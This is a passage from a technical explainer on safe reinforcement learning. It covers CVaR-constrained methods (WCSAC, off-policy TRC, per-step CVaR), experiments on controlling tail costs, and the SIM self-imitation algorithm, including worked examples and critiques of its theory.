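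With a budget of 25, the shortcut correctly rejects B despite underestimating its CVaR by a third. It wrongly accepts the policy in the second row and wrongly rejects the one in the third. For a given mean and standard deviation, the CVaR at α = 0.1 can be at most the mean plus three standard deviations. Policy B reaches that maximum, so the shortcut's underestimate is as large as it can be for that mean and standard deviation. If the shortcut used 3 instead of 1.755, it would never underestimate the CVaR, but the agent would be much more cautious when costs follow a bell curve.

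*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) defends the Gaussian critic on practical grounds. The algorithm needs a CVaR for every stored step at every update, and computing it directly from the Gaussian's formula saves a lot of computation. The paper adds that the Gaussian's thin tail matters less when a collision has a bounded cost, and that the Gaussian applies only to one state and action at a time, so costs across all actions can still have several peaks. This helps if the action determines whether a trajectory has a low or high cost, but not if chance determines it later, because the future cost of a single action then has two peaks as well.

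In a longer article, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (2022), Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian version may underestimate cost. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) point out in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that WCSAC sets λ from the critic's estimate, so if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, λ stays too low and the agent keeps violating the constraint. Kim and Oh (2022) report the opposite problem in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, where heavy violations at the start raise λ so high that the policy becomes far too cautious. Either can happen, depending on how quickly the critic learns about the tail.

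### Critics that learn the shape of the distribution

A distributional critic estimates the distribution of costs directly, without assuming a bell curve. A common version outputs a set of quantiles. The 95% quantile, for example, is the cost that 95% of trajectories stay below. Training penalizes low and high estimates unequally. For the 95% quantile, an estimate that is too low counts 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the estimate settles where only 5% of the observed costs exceed it.

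With ten evenly spaced quantiles, a perfect critic for policy B would output 10 nine times and 110 once. Averaging the top tenth of the outputs gives 110, the correct CVaR. In their longer article, Yang and colleagues found that quantile regression made agents more cautious than the Gaussian version did and controlled risk well in complex environments. *Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (2022), by the same group, used an implicit quantile network, which takes the desired fraction as an input, so it can estimate any quantile. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) set up a general model that accepts several definitions of safety, so a designer isn't tied to CVaR.

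A more flexible critic doesn't add data about rare events. The top quantile for policy B still depends on one trajectory in ten, and a critic trained without any costly trajectories can't predict one. The critic also usually estimates something other than the CVaR the designer cares about. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) points out that the critic predicts the discounted cost still to come from a given state and action, while a safety test adds up the undiscounted costs of complete trajectories. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* deals with part of this by setting λ from the measured CVaR of recent trajectories and using the quantile critic only to evaluate actions.

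### Trust regions for CVaR

Kim and Oh replaced WCSAC's penalty with a limit on each update, as in CPO. Their first method, TRC, could learn only from the current policy's trajectories. The 2022 version, off-policy TRC, also learns from older data, so it has many more trajectories for estimating the tail.

It keeps the Gaussian formula and therefore needs the mean and variance of a new policy's cost before that policy has run. The variance is the average squared cost minus the square of the average cost. If $J_C$ is the expected discounted trajectory cost and $J_S$ the expected square of that cost, the estimates for a new policy π′ are

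$$\hat J_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}A^C(s,a)\Big],$$

$$\hat J_S(\pi')=J_S(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}A^S(s,a)\Big].$$

The current policy is π, and μ is the older policy that produced the stored data. The second average also gives later steps less weight. The advantage $A^S$ measures how much an action raises the expected square of the trajectory cost compared with the policy's usual behaviour. The ratio π′/μ corrects for the new policy π′ choosing the stored actions more or less often than μ did.

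Ignoring discounting, policy B has a $J_C$ of 20 and a $J_S$ of 1,300. Suppose an update changes these to 21 and 1,000. The standard deviation would fall from 30 to 23.6, and the estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 would fall from 73 to 62. The update would be an increase in cost under CPO but an improvement under a CVaR constraint.

Kim and Oh bound the error of the estimate. The true CVaR is at most

$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha(\pi')+\Big(\frac{4\gamma\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\epsilon_{\text{CVaR}}\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\Big)D(\mu,\pi')\,D(\pi,\pi'),$$

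where $D$ is the distance between two policies' action probabilities in the state where they differ most, $\epsilon_C$ is the largest cost advantage in size, and $\epsilon_{\text{CVaR}}$ collects the error in the standard deviation. The error disappears when the new policy equals the current one. With γ = 0.99, $\epsilon_C$ = 0.1 and both distances at 0.05, the first term alone adds about 10.

The bound assumes Gaussian costs, so it doesn't cover the gap between 73 and 110. Its proof also replaces the sum of two standard deviations in a denominator with the CVaR estimate, which is valid only if the sum is at least as large as the estimate. The paper doesn't show this, and it is false when costs hardly vary. Policy A, for example, always costs 20, so its standard deviation is zero but its CVaR is 20.

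The practical algorithm leaves out the error term and instead restricts the size of the update. The permitted step shrinks as the current policy moves away from the stored data. Let δ be the usual size of the trust region. If the KL divergence between the old and current policies is also δ, the new policy may move by only 38% of δ, and if the divergence is 10δ, by only 8%. When no permitted step meets the CVaR limit, the algorithm takes a recovery step, as CPO does.

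Kim and Oh also suggest a way to choose α. To keep costs under the limit with 95% probability, the designer picks an α of about 0.125, which gives a multiplier of 1.645. This again assumes that costs follow a bell curve. With a limit of 70, policy B would pass because its estimated cost is 69, even though a tenth of its trajectories would have a cost of 110.

They tested the method at α = 0.125 on two walking robots, three Safety Gym robots and a wheeled robot called Jackal, and compared it with the same method at α = 1, which limits only the average. Both versions beat CPO, TRC, WCSAC and a sampling-based CVaR method on a score that divides total reward by one plus the number of unsafe steps. The CVaR version had fewer unsafe steps in training than the average-cost version on three tasks and a similar number on the other two simulated tasks, but it scored lower on one of the walking robots.

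On the real Jackal, the CVaR version and the original TRC completed ten episodes without a collision or an unsafe step, while CPO had one failure. This is weak evidence about rare events, because a robot that fails in 10% of episodes would still have a 35% chance of completing ten without failure. Kim and Oh also counted unsafe steps rather than reporting the CVaR of the trajectory costs. On one navigation task, increasing the batch from 2,000 to 10,000 steps reduced unsafe steps during training from 85,211 to 27,951, but it also lowered the return from 17.1 to 14.6.

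*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) introduces a later method that combines a trust region with a distributional critic. The method can handle several risk constraints at once, even when no single update satisfies them all.

### A limit on the worst steps

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses the cut-off formula differently. It applies optimized certainty equivalents, a family of risk measures that includes CVaR, to the rewards or costs of single steps, weighted by the occupancy measure. These measures combine a cut-off with an average, as Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula does.

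For costs, the per-step CVaR is

$$\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho^\pi}\Big[\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\big(c(s,a)-\nu\big)^+\Big].$$

Once ν is fixed, this is the average of a modified step cost, $\nu+(c-\nu)^+/\alpha$, so the problem is an ordinary CMDP and Paternain and colleagues' proof that there is no duality gap applies. The amount by which a whole trajectory's cost exceeds a cut-off can't be split into step costs this way unless the state includes the running total. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody has shown a comparable link between Chow and colleagues' Lagrangian and the original problem.

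The reformulation is exact if rewards and costs are bounded and if, at every cut-off in some range around the best one, some policy meets the constraints with some margin. Using a policy network adds an error proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, as in Paternain and colleagues' result. Nobody knows the right range in advance, so the practical algorithm searches all cut-offs and may find only an approximate solution. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the reformulation is still exact without the condition on the range.

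The algorithm uses PPO to find a nearly optimal policy for the current ν and λ, then adjusts both numbers and repeats. This takes a lot of computation, because every adjustment needs a newly trained policy.

However, per-step CVaR doesn't reveal the problem with policy B. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs 1. Ignoring discounting, 2% of steps are unsafe under both A and B, since both cost 20 on average. The worst tenth of steps then has one unsafe step for every four safe ones, so the per-step CVaR is 0.2 for both policies. When costs are 0 or 1, per-step CVaR is the fraction of unsafe steps divided by α, up to a maximum of 1, so limiting it is equivalent to limiting the average cost.

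Per-step CVaR is more informative when costs vary in size. Suppose one robot always drives at speed 2, and another drives at speed 1 for 90% of every trajectory and at speed 11 for the rest. Total speed over a trajectory is the same for both, so the CVaR of the total can't distinguish them. At α = 0.1, the per-step CVaR is 2 for the first and 11 for the second. Per-step CVaR also reflects dangerous steps late in a trajectory better than a discounted total does. As α approaches zero, it approaches the cost of the worst possible step at any time.

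Lee and colleagues tested the method on four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks and on tasks with a speed limit. They added random noise to the agent's actions to create risk. The table shows averages over the last ten evaluation episodes in the navigation tasks.

| Task | Cost, plain PPO | Cost, per-step CVaR | Return, plain PPO | Return, per-step CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
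| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The agent avoided every hazard in these episodes, though on Button it gave up almost 90% of the return. Because the navigation costs were 0 or 1, the constraint worked as a strict limit on the average, so the zero costs are little evidence of tail control. The speed tasks are a better test of the risk measure, and in them the learned cut-off matched the corresponding upper quantile of the agent's speeds, as the theory predicts.

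### Does the tail come within budget in practice?

Tetteh and Fleming measured how large the tail is under standard methods. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest costs. The results for a Safety-Gymnasium goal task with a budget of 25 are averages over three or four training runs.

| Method | Return | Average cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
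| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO met the average budget, and the worst tenth of its episodes still had costs more than five times the budget. The other four methods exceeded both limits, so their high tail costs come partly from failing to control the average.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger approaches on two navigation tasks, using 38 training runs. They avoided states that a critic judged unsafe, added the remaining budget to the state as in Sauté RL, set λ from the CVaR of the last ten episodes, or combined a λ set this way with a 32-quantile critic. All four failed in the same way, with the return falling towards zero as the penalty grew while the CVaR stayed above about 130. They ran each configuration only once, and tried only four configurations of the Sauté version.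 Sootla and colleagues had reported much better results for Sauté RL in Safety Gym.

Cautious agents earn little reward, perhaps because they explore too little. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) extends WCSAC with a separate policy for collecting data. Given the critics' uncertainty, this policy favours actions that could plausibly have high reward and low CVaR. Tetteh and Fleming adapted the idea into OQ-SAC, which has three quantile cost critics, penalises the average of the top quarter of their quantiles, and uses a fixed λ for each task.

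OQ-SAC worked well on tasks where a simulated robot runs under a speed limit. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it had a return of 2,868 and a CVaR of zero, while SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 3,255 and a CVaR of 597. OQ-SAC kept the CVaR within budget in every run on three of the four running tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. On four navigation tasks, it never kept the CVaR within budget, with values from 204 to 468, and its average returns were below 5. On one of these tasks, the average cost was 20, which was under budget, but the CVaR was 204.

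Success on the running tasks may not require a CVaR penalty. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised average cost also stayed within the CVaR limit in every run on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. Ordinary Lagrangian methods trained with a lower cost budget did too, in tests with a single run each. WCSAC stayed within the limit on two of the four running tasks.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, every OQ-SAC episode was within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On a navigation task with buttons to press, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of episodes were safe. On a harder goal task, safe episodes earned almost nothing. Every success was on a running task, so other differences between running and navigating could also explain these results. Varying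 the number of hazards in the goal task gives a little more evidence. With one hazard, the CVaR was 41 and the return was about 27. With eight, the return was about the same, but the CVaR was 177. With sixteen, the CVaR was 397 and the return was only 6.8. Each setting had one run, and the result for two hazards didn't fit the pattern.

Lee and colleagues' zero-cost result on the goal task seems to contradict the finding that no method controls the tail there. Their agent trained for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Tetteh and Fleming's, and earned about 60% of the return of unconstrained PPO. The other methods may have needed longer training or a stricter limit on the average cost. But ten episodes are too few to tell, as in the test on the real Jackal.

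## How does an agent learn by imitating good trajectories and avoiding bad ones?

Even an agent that usually exceeds its cost limit may produce some safe trajectories with high returns, as on Tetteh and Fleming's button task. The agent could collect these trajectories and learn to repeat them, without penalizing cost or limiting each update. Hoang and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called SIM, short for self-imitation based safe reinforcement learning. SIM also collects the agent's bad trajectories and trains the agent to avoid them.

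### Imitating past successes

Imitation learning usually starts from an expert's demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to give high probability to the expert's action in each recorded state. In self-imitation learning, the agent imitates its own past episodes instead of an expert's.

Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, store past episodes and train the policy to minimise

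$$-\ln\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(R-V(s)\big)^+,$$

where $R$ is the return that followed action $a$ in the stored episode and $V(s)$ is the critic's current estimate for that state. Suppose the critic expects a return of 5 from a junction. If the agent once turned left there and earned 8, the weight is 3, and the update makes turning left more likely. If it once turned right and earned 2, the weight is 0 and nothing changes. An ordinary policy gradient would make turning right less likely, but self-imitation ignores actions that did worse than expected.

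The agent ignores low-return trajectories because a low return doesn't prove that an action was bad. A better policy might have done well after the same action. A high return is more informative. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has earned a return of 8 after turning left can earn at least 8 that way again, but in a random environment the 8 may have been luck.

Oh and colleagues mainly wanted to improve exploration. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent gets a small reward for picking up a key, which it then needs to open a door. Their baseline algorithm often found the key but never learned to fetch it reliably. With self-imitation, it quickly learned to do so and went on to open the door. They warn that self-imitation can do harm if small nearby rewards distract the agent from larger, more distant ones. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) describes a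 related problem in language-model agents, where self-imitation makes the agent's behaviour much less varied.

Self-imitation does not account for cost, so if a robot earns an unusually high return by cutting across hazards, self-imitation trains it to do so again.

### Learning from failures

In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) had already studied what a robot can learn from people who try to demonstrate a task and fail. They examined two methods that deliberately avoid repeating the person's mistakes.

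Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, used successful and failed demonstrations together. Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward function that would explain the demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. A failed demonstration is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the whole attempt may have been wrong or only one aspect of it. Their method, IRLF, therefore describes behaviour by a list of features, such as being close to a person, and gives each feature two weights:

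$$r(s,a)=\sum_k\big(w^D_k+w^F_k\big)\,f_k(s,a).$$

The algorithm adjusts $w^D_k$ step by step until the policy shows feature $k$ as often as the successful demonstrations do. The other weight comes directly from the failures:

$$w^F_k=\frac{\mu^\pi_k-\mu^F_k}{\lambda},$$

where $\mu^\pi_k$ is the policy's average total of feature $k$ over a trajectory and $\mu^F_k$ is the average in the failed demonstrations. The constant λ is not a price here. It controls how little the failures count.

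Suppose the failed demonstrations spend 12 steps close to people on average, the current policy spends 4, and λ is 20. Then $w^F$ is −0.4, a penalty of 0.4 for each step close to a person. Now suppose successful and failed demonstrations both spend about 30 steps facing the target. A policy that matches the successes will do the same, so $w^F$ for this feature is close to zero. The robot can therefore learn from a partial failure without avoiding everything the demonstrator did.

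λ starts high and shrinks to a fixed minimum, so the failures have little influence at first. Without this schedule, small changes in $w^D$ could cause large jumps in $w^F$. In a simulation where a robot had to reach a target and avoid a moving obstacle, IRLF generalised better than a method that used only the successes, at least when successes were scarce. It also did better on data from a real telepresence robot.

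SIM was not the first imitation learning method to avoid bad demonstrations, although Hoang and colleagues write that it was, to the best of their knowledge. Grollman and Billard published the idea twelve years earlier, and Shiarlis and colleagues had already combined it with imitation of successes. *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is another earlier example. SafeDICE, released the same year as SIM's preprint, learns to avoid the bad trajectories in a fixed data set, according to *SafeMIL* (2025). SIM is more distinctive in that the agent generates the good and bad trajectories itself, the labels depend on both return and a cost budget, and the two sets grow during training.

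### Sorting the trajectories

SIM uses the budget $d$ and two thresholds on the return, $R_G$ and a lower one, $R_B$. A trajectory is good if

$$R(\tau)\ge R_G\quad\text{and}\quad C(\tau)\le d,$$

and bad if

$$R(\tau)<R_B\quad\text{or}\quad C(\tau)>d.$$

With a budget of 25, $R_G=20$ and $R_B=12$, five trajectories would get these labels:

| Return | Trajectory cost | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 10 | good |
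| 16 | 10 | neither |
| 8 | 10 | bad |
| 30 | 26 | bad |
| 30 | 110 | bad |

The size of the overspend makes no difference. A harmless but unproductive trajectory also gets the same label as a dangerous one.

A variant for CVaR constraints adds a safety margin. It uses the Gaussian multiplier from WCSAC and counts a trajectory as good only if

$$C(\tau)+0.80\,\sigma\le d,$$

where σ is the standard deviation of cost across the collected trajectories and 0.80 is the multiplier for α = 0.5. With a budget of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, a good trajectory can cost at most 17. This rule is really a tighter budget for each trajectory, since a single trajectory has no CVaR. Under policy B, whose standard deviation is 30, the highest acceptable cost would be 1, and even its trajectories with a cost of 10 would no longer be good.

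### Cloning with a bounded penalty

The most direct way to use the labels is behaviour cloning with a second term for the bad trajectories. Starting from an initial policy $\pi_0$, Hoang and colleagues define the objective

$$\max_\pi\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\Big[\sum_t\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]-(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\Big[\sum_t\varphi\big(\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Both averages are over trajectories from $\pi_0$, and β (λ in the paper) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two terms. The function φ rises with its input but stays within a finite range.

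Without φ, the second term would dominate. Raising the probability of a good action from 50% to 100% improves the first logarithm by only 0.69. Cutting the probability of a bad action from 1% to 0.01% improves the second by 4.6, and every further hundredfold cut adds another 4.6. The objective would have no maximum, and training would mostly make rare bad actions even rarer. Using $\varphi(x)=e^x$, for example, prevents this by turning the logarithm back into a probability. Cutting the bad action's probability from 1% to zero then improves the second term by only 0.01.

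### What the theory guarantees

Suppose we run the initial policy, delete every bad trajectory and keep the others in the same proportions. We call a policy that produces exactly this mixture the filtered policy. Hoang and colleagues prove that if the filtered policy exists, it is optimal for the cloning objective at any β above zero. The proof treats every trajectory that isn't bad as good, so unlike the table above, it has no middle group.

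Their first proposition assumes that the initial policy is within its average budget. It also uses a narrower definition of bad, which requires a trajectory to exceed the budget and earn no more than the initial policy's average return $\bar R$. The filtered policy is then still within the average budget, and its average return rises by

$$\frac{\sum_{\tau\,\text{bad}}P_0(\tau)\,\big(\bar R-R(\tau)\big)}{1-P_0(\text{bad})},$$

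where $P_0$ is the probability under the initial policy. This can't be negative, because no bad trajectory earns more than $\bar R$.

The paper illustrates the result with a small deterministic task that has six states and four routes. From the start $s_0$, the agent goes to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. From $s_1$, it goes to $s_2$, $s_3$ or $s_4$ with equal probability, and every route ends at $s_5$.

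| Route | Return | Cost | Initial probability | Filtered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| via $s_1$ and $s_3$ | 3 | 4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| via $s_1$ and $s_4$ | 4 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| via $s_1$ and $s_2$ | 5 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| via $s_2$ only | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The initial policy's average return is 3.5. With a budget of 3, only the route via $s_3$ is bad, because it is over budget and its return is below 3.5. Removing this route and dividing the other probabilities by 5/6 gives the last column. The average return rises by 0.1 to 3.6, which matches the formula's $(1/6\times0.5)/(5/6)=0.1$. To get these probabilities, the agent goes to $s_1$ with probability 2/5 and from there chooses $s_2$ or $s_4$ with equal probability.

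The costs in the table average 1.83 before filtering and 1.40 after it, but Hoang and colleagues report 2 and 1.6. Both of their figures would be right if $s_4$ had a cost of 2 instead of 1, so the paper's cost table probably contains a misprint. Filtering lowers the average cost in either case.

The improvement is small compared with what is possible, since the agent could earn 5 within budget by always taking the route via $s_1$ and $s_2$. Filtering again wouldn't help, because no remaining route is over budget. SIM's own labels work better here. With $R_G$ at 3.5, only the routes that earn 4 and 5 are good, and cloning them in equal proportions gives an average return of 4.5. Raising $R_G$ to 4.5 would then leave only the best route.

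Hoang and colleagues' second proposition is that when β = 0, so that the agent learns only from bad trajectories, any policy that avoids the bad set is optimal, regardless of what else it does. In their example, three routes have returns of 2, 3 and 8 and costs of 5, 1 and 1, and the budget is 2. The initial policy takes them with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, for an average return of 5.8 (the paper gives 5.6). Only the first route is bad. A policy that avoids it but takes the second route four times out of five has an average return of 4. The filtered policy would keep the remaining routes in their original ratio of one to three, for an average return of 6.75.

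Learning only from bad trajectories doesn't always give a policy within the average budget, contrary to the same proposition. In the safe-or-risky example, where the budget is 20, the 50:50 policy earns 5.5 on average. The risky trajectory earns 10, so it isn't bad under the narrow definition, even though it costs 40. A policy that always takes the risk therefore avoids every bad trajectory but has twice the permitted cost. The published proof covers only the proposition's claim about reward.

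The third proposition changes the definition of bad to suit other situations:

- If bad trajectories are those with no more than the average return and more than the average cost, the filtered policy has at least the initial policy's return and at most its cost.
- If the initial policy is over budget and every trajectory over budget counts as bad, the filtered policy is within budget.
- If the cost function is unknown but an oracle identifies every violation, the filtered policy is also within budget.

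Only the first of these includes a guarantee about the return. SIM labels every over-budget trajectory as bad, including those with high returns. If training removed all of them, the policy would be within budget, but its return could fall.

### When no policy can filter out the bad trajectories

All these results assume that some policy gives every bad trajectory a probability of zero. The guarantees for the filtered policy also require the other trajectories to keep their original proportions. Random transitions can make it impossible to meet both conditions. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut with a return of 10 or a detour with a return of 4. The shortcut usually has zero cost, but one time in ten the robot slips into a hazard and incurs a cost of 30. The cost budget is 25, and the initial policy takes each route half the time.

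| Outcome | Initial probability | Filtered probability |
|---|---|---|
| shortcut without a slip | 45% | 47.4% |
| shortcut with a slip | 5% | 0% |
| detour | 50% | 52.6% |

No policy can produce the last column, because the robot chooses the shortcut before it knows whether it will slip. It can avoid all slips only by always taking the detour. An agent that imitates the successful shortcuts copies trajectories that succeeded partly by luck, and this problem gets worse when the agent can't collect new data.

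Filtering can also fail in a deterministic environment. If the robot reaches the junction with an accumulated cost of 2, the shortcut can be part of a good trajectory, but if it arrives with 22, taking the shortcut makes the trajectory bad. SIM as published doesn't include the accumulated cost in the state, so its policy can't take the shortcut in the first case and avoid it in the second.

Hoang and colleagues recognise that a policy with no bad trajectories may not exist. They argue informally that it still helps to make actions less likely when they are more common in bad trajectories than in good ones. They also advise against very selective labels, which can make the filtered policy harder to reach.

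### From actions to visits

The theory covers behaviour cloning, but SIM doesn't use it in practice. Cloning teaches the policy what to do only in states that appear in the recorded trajectories. If a small error takes the robot to a state outside those trajectories, it has no example to follow, and errors can build up. Hoang and colleagues expect that cloning would need a huge number of samples to work well.

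SIM instead compares occupancy measures, which describe how often each state-action pair occurs. An action then counts for the states it leads to as well as for its similarity to a recorded action. If $\rho^\pi$, $\rho^G$ and $\rho^B$ are the occupancy measures of the current policy, the good set and the bad set, the natural objective is

$$\min_\pi\;\beta\,\text{KL}(\rho^\pi\,\|\,\rho^G)-(1-\beta)\,\text{KL}(\rho^\pi\,\|\,\rho^B).$$

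This pulls the policy's visits towards those of the good trajectories and pushes them away from those of the bad ones.

The difficulty is that nobody knows these frequencies exactly in a task with continuous states. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, dealt with this in ordinary imitation learning by training a classifier, the discriminator, alongside the policy. In the notation of *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey, their method (GAIL) solves

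$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho^\pi}[\ln D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho^E}[\ln(1-D(s,a))],$$

where $\rho^E$ is the expert's occupancy measure. The discriminator $D$ learns to output high values for the agent's behaviour and low values for the expert's. The policy learns to behave so that $D$ can't tell the two apart. *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) applied the same method to an agent's own good trajectories.

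A GAIL-style version of SIM would need one discriminator for the good set and another for the bad set. Hoang and colleagues found this unstable and looked for an objective with a single classifier. They average the agent's visits with the good ones,

$$\rho^{mix}=\tfrac12\big(\rho^\pi+\rho^G\big),$$

and train the policy to make this mixture as different as possible from the bad set, which means maximising $\text{KL}(\rho^{mix}\,\|\,\rho^B)$.

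### The classifier and its sign

The classifier $K(s,a)$ outputs a number between 0 and 1. It learns by maximising

$$J(K,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho^B}[\ln K]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho^\pi}[\ln(1-K)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho^G}[\ln(1-K)].$$

The first term rewards high values of $K$ on bad data, and the other two reward low values on the agent's own data and on good data. For any one state-action pair, the objective has the form

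$$\rho^B\ln K+\rho^{mix}\ln(1-K).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $K$ to zero gives $\rho^B/K=\rho^{mix}/(1-K)$, and therefore

$$K^*=\frac{\rho^B}{\rho^B+\rho^{mix}},\qquad \frac{1-K^*}{K^*}=\frac{\rho^{mix}}{\rho^B}.$$

The KL divergence is by definition the average of $\ln(\rho^{mix}/\rho^B)$ over the mixture, so

$$\text{KL}(\rho^{mix}\,\|\,\rho^B)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho^{mix}}\Big[\ln\frac{1-K^*}{K^*}\Big].$$

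Half of the mixture comes from the good set, which the current policy can't change. With $K$ fixed for the moment, the agent can increase the divergence by maximising the discounted sum of

$$r_K(s,a)=\ln\frac{1-K(s,a)}{K(s,a)}$$

over its own trajectories. This works like any other reward, so PPO can maximise it.

| Action | Share of bad visits | Share of good visits | Share of agent's visits | $K$ | Reward $r_K$ |
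|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cutting across a hazard | 6% | 1% | 3% | 0.75 | −1.10 |
| driving across open floor | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0.50 | 0 |
| driving round the hazard | 1% | 5% | 3% | 0.20 | 1.39 |

The fraction in the paper's KL formula is upside down, so the policy update uses the reward $\ln(K/(1-K))$. This reward would be +1.10 for cutting across the hazard and −1.39 for driving round it. Combined with the classifier objective above, it would train the agent to imitate the bad trajectories.

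This is probably a mistake in the write-up that didn't affect the experiments. Hoang and colleagues explain in an appendix that they replaced the logarithms in $J$ with bounded quadratic terms for stability. That change reverses $K$, making it low on bad data and high on good data, so a reward that rises with $K$ has the right sign.

The corrected sign also fits Hoang and colleagues' description of SIM as non-adversarial. GAIL trains the policy to make the discriminator's task harder, whereas SIM trains it to move away from the bad set, which makes the classifier's task easier. They credit this cooperation between the two networks for the stable training they observed.

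However, $r_K$ depends much more on the bad set than on the good one. Suppose the agent spends 3% of its time on a new behaviour that never occurs in good trajectories and makes up 0.01% of visits in bad ones. The mixture share is 1.5%, which is 150 times the bad share, so the reward is about 5, far more than the reward for driving round the hazard, which is typical of good trajectories. If the new behaviour makes the agent exceed the cost limit, its trajectories soon join the bad set and the reward falls. If it leads to trajectories that are neither good nor bad, nothing corrects the reward. Gaps in the bad set may also matter for methods that can't collect more data. *DexDICE* (2026) reports that SafeDICE broke its cost limit on 20 of 38 tasks and attributes this to a bad set that didn't cover enough unsafe behaviour.

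$K$ also takes only the current state and action as input. It must score each step, although its training labels apply to whole trajectories. A trajectory that exceeds the cost limit with 26 steps in hazards also contains 974 harmless steps, and all 1,000 count as bad data. This works when harmless steps are equally common in good and bad trajectories, because their scores then stay close to zero. But at the junction, the shortcut gets the same score whether the robot arrives with an accumulated cost of 2 or 22.

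*On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) uses a similar classifier where rewards are rare. The classifier provides a reward at every step by measuring how much the agent's behaviour differs from past failures.

### One round of SIM

SIM starts from a policy that another algorithm has already trained. Hoang and colleagues usually used PPO-Lagrangian and gave it a looser budget, 28 instead of the final 18. A looser budget allows higher returns, and some of the resulting trajectories still cost less than 18. One round then goes as follows:

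1. The current policy runs for a batch of episodes. The Safety Gym experiments had a buffer of 50,000 steps, enough for 50 full episodes.
2. The algorithm sets $R_B$ to the batch's average return minus one standard deviation. In Safety Gym, $R_B$ has a ceiling of $R_G/2$ or $R_G-5$, whichever is higher.
3. It labels each new trajectory and adds the good and bad ones to their sets.
4. It updates $K$ with data from the bad set, the good set and the new batch.
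5. It calculates $r_K$ for every step in the batch.
6. A policy gradient method such as PPO updates the policy with $r_K$ as the reward, and the next round begins.

The task's own reward and cost affect the policy only through the labels that mark trajectories as good or bad. SIM therefore needs no Lagrange multiplier or cost critic at this stage, although PPO-Lagrangian, which produces the initial policy, needs both.

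Suppose $R_G$ is 20 and the first batch has an average return of 16 with a standard deviation of 4, so $R_B$ is 12. A low-cost trajectory with a return of 14 goes into neither set. In a later batch, the average is 19 and the standard deviation is 3, which would make $R_B$ 16, but it is capped at 15. A new trajectory with a return of 14 therefore counts as bad. The published algorithm doesn't relabel old trajectories, so the earlier one stays out of both sets.

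By default, $R_G$ stays fixed at about the initial policy's average return. This can be a problem when the initial policy is poor. In one test, Hoang and colleagues started SIM from six random policies on a task where the robot pushes a block, and one of the six runs never reached a high return. For that run they tried a moving threshold,

$$R_G=\text{average return}+2\times\text{standard deviation},$$

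which they recalculated for every batch, and the agent then learned the task. With an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, for example, the agent would need a return of only 4 to produce a good trajectory. If returns follow a bell curve, about one trajectory in 44 clears this threshold, or roughly one per batch of 50, and it must also be within budget. Hoang and colleagues found that the moving threshold did worse than a high fixed one when the agent could reach the fixed one.

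### Stricter than an average budget

SIM compares each trajectory with the budget separately, whereas the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits the average trajectory cost. Hoang and colleagues nevertheless present SIM as a way to solve the CMDP without changing its constraint. If SIM removed every bad trajectory, the policy would satisfy the strictest of the four readings of the constraint, because every trajectory would stay within the budget.

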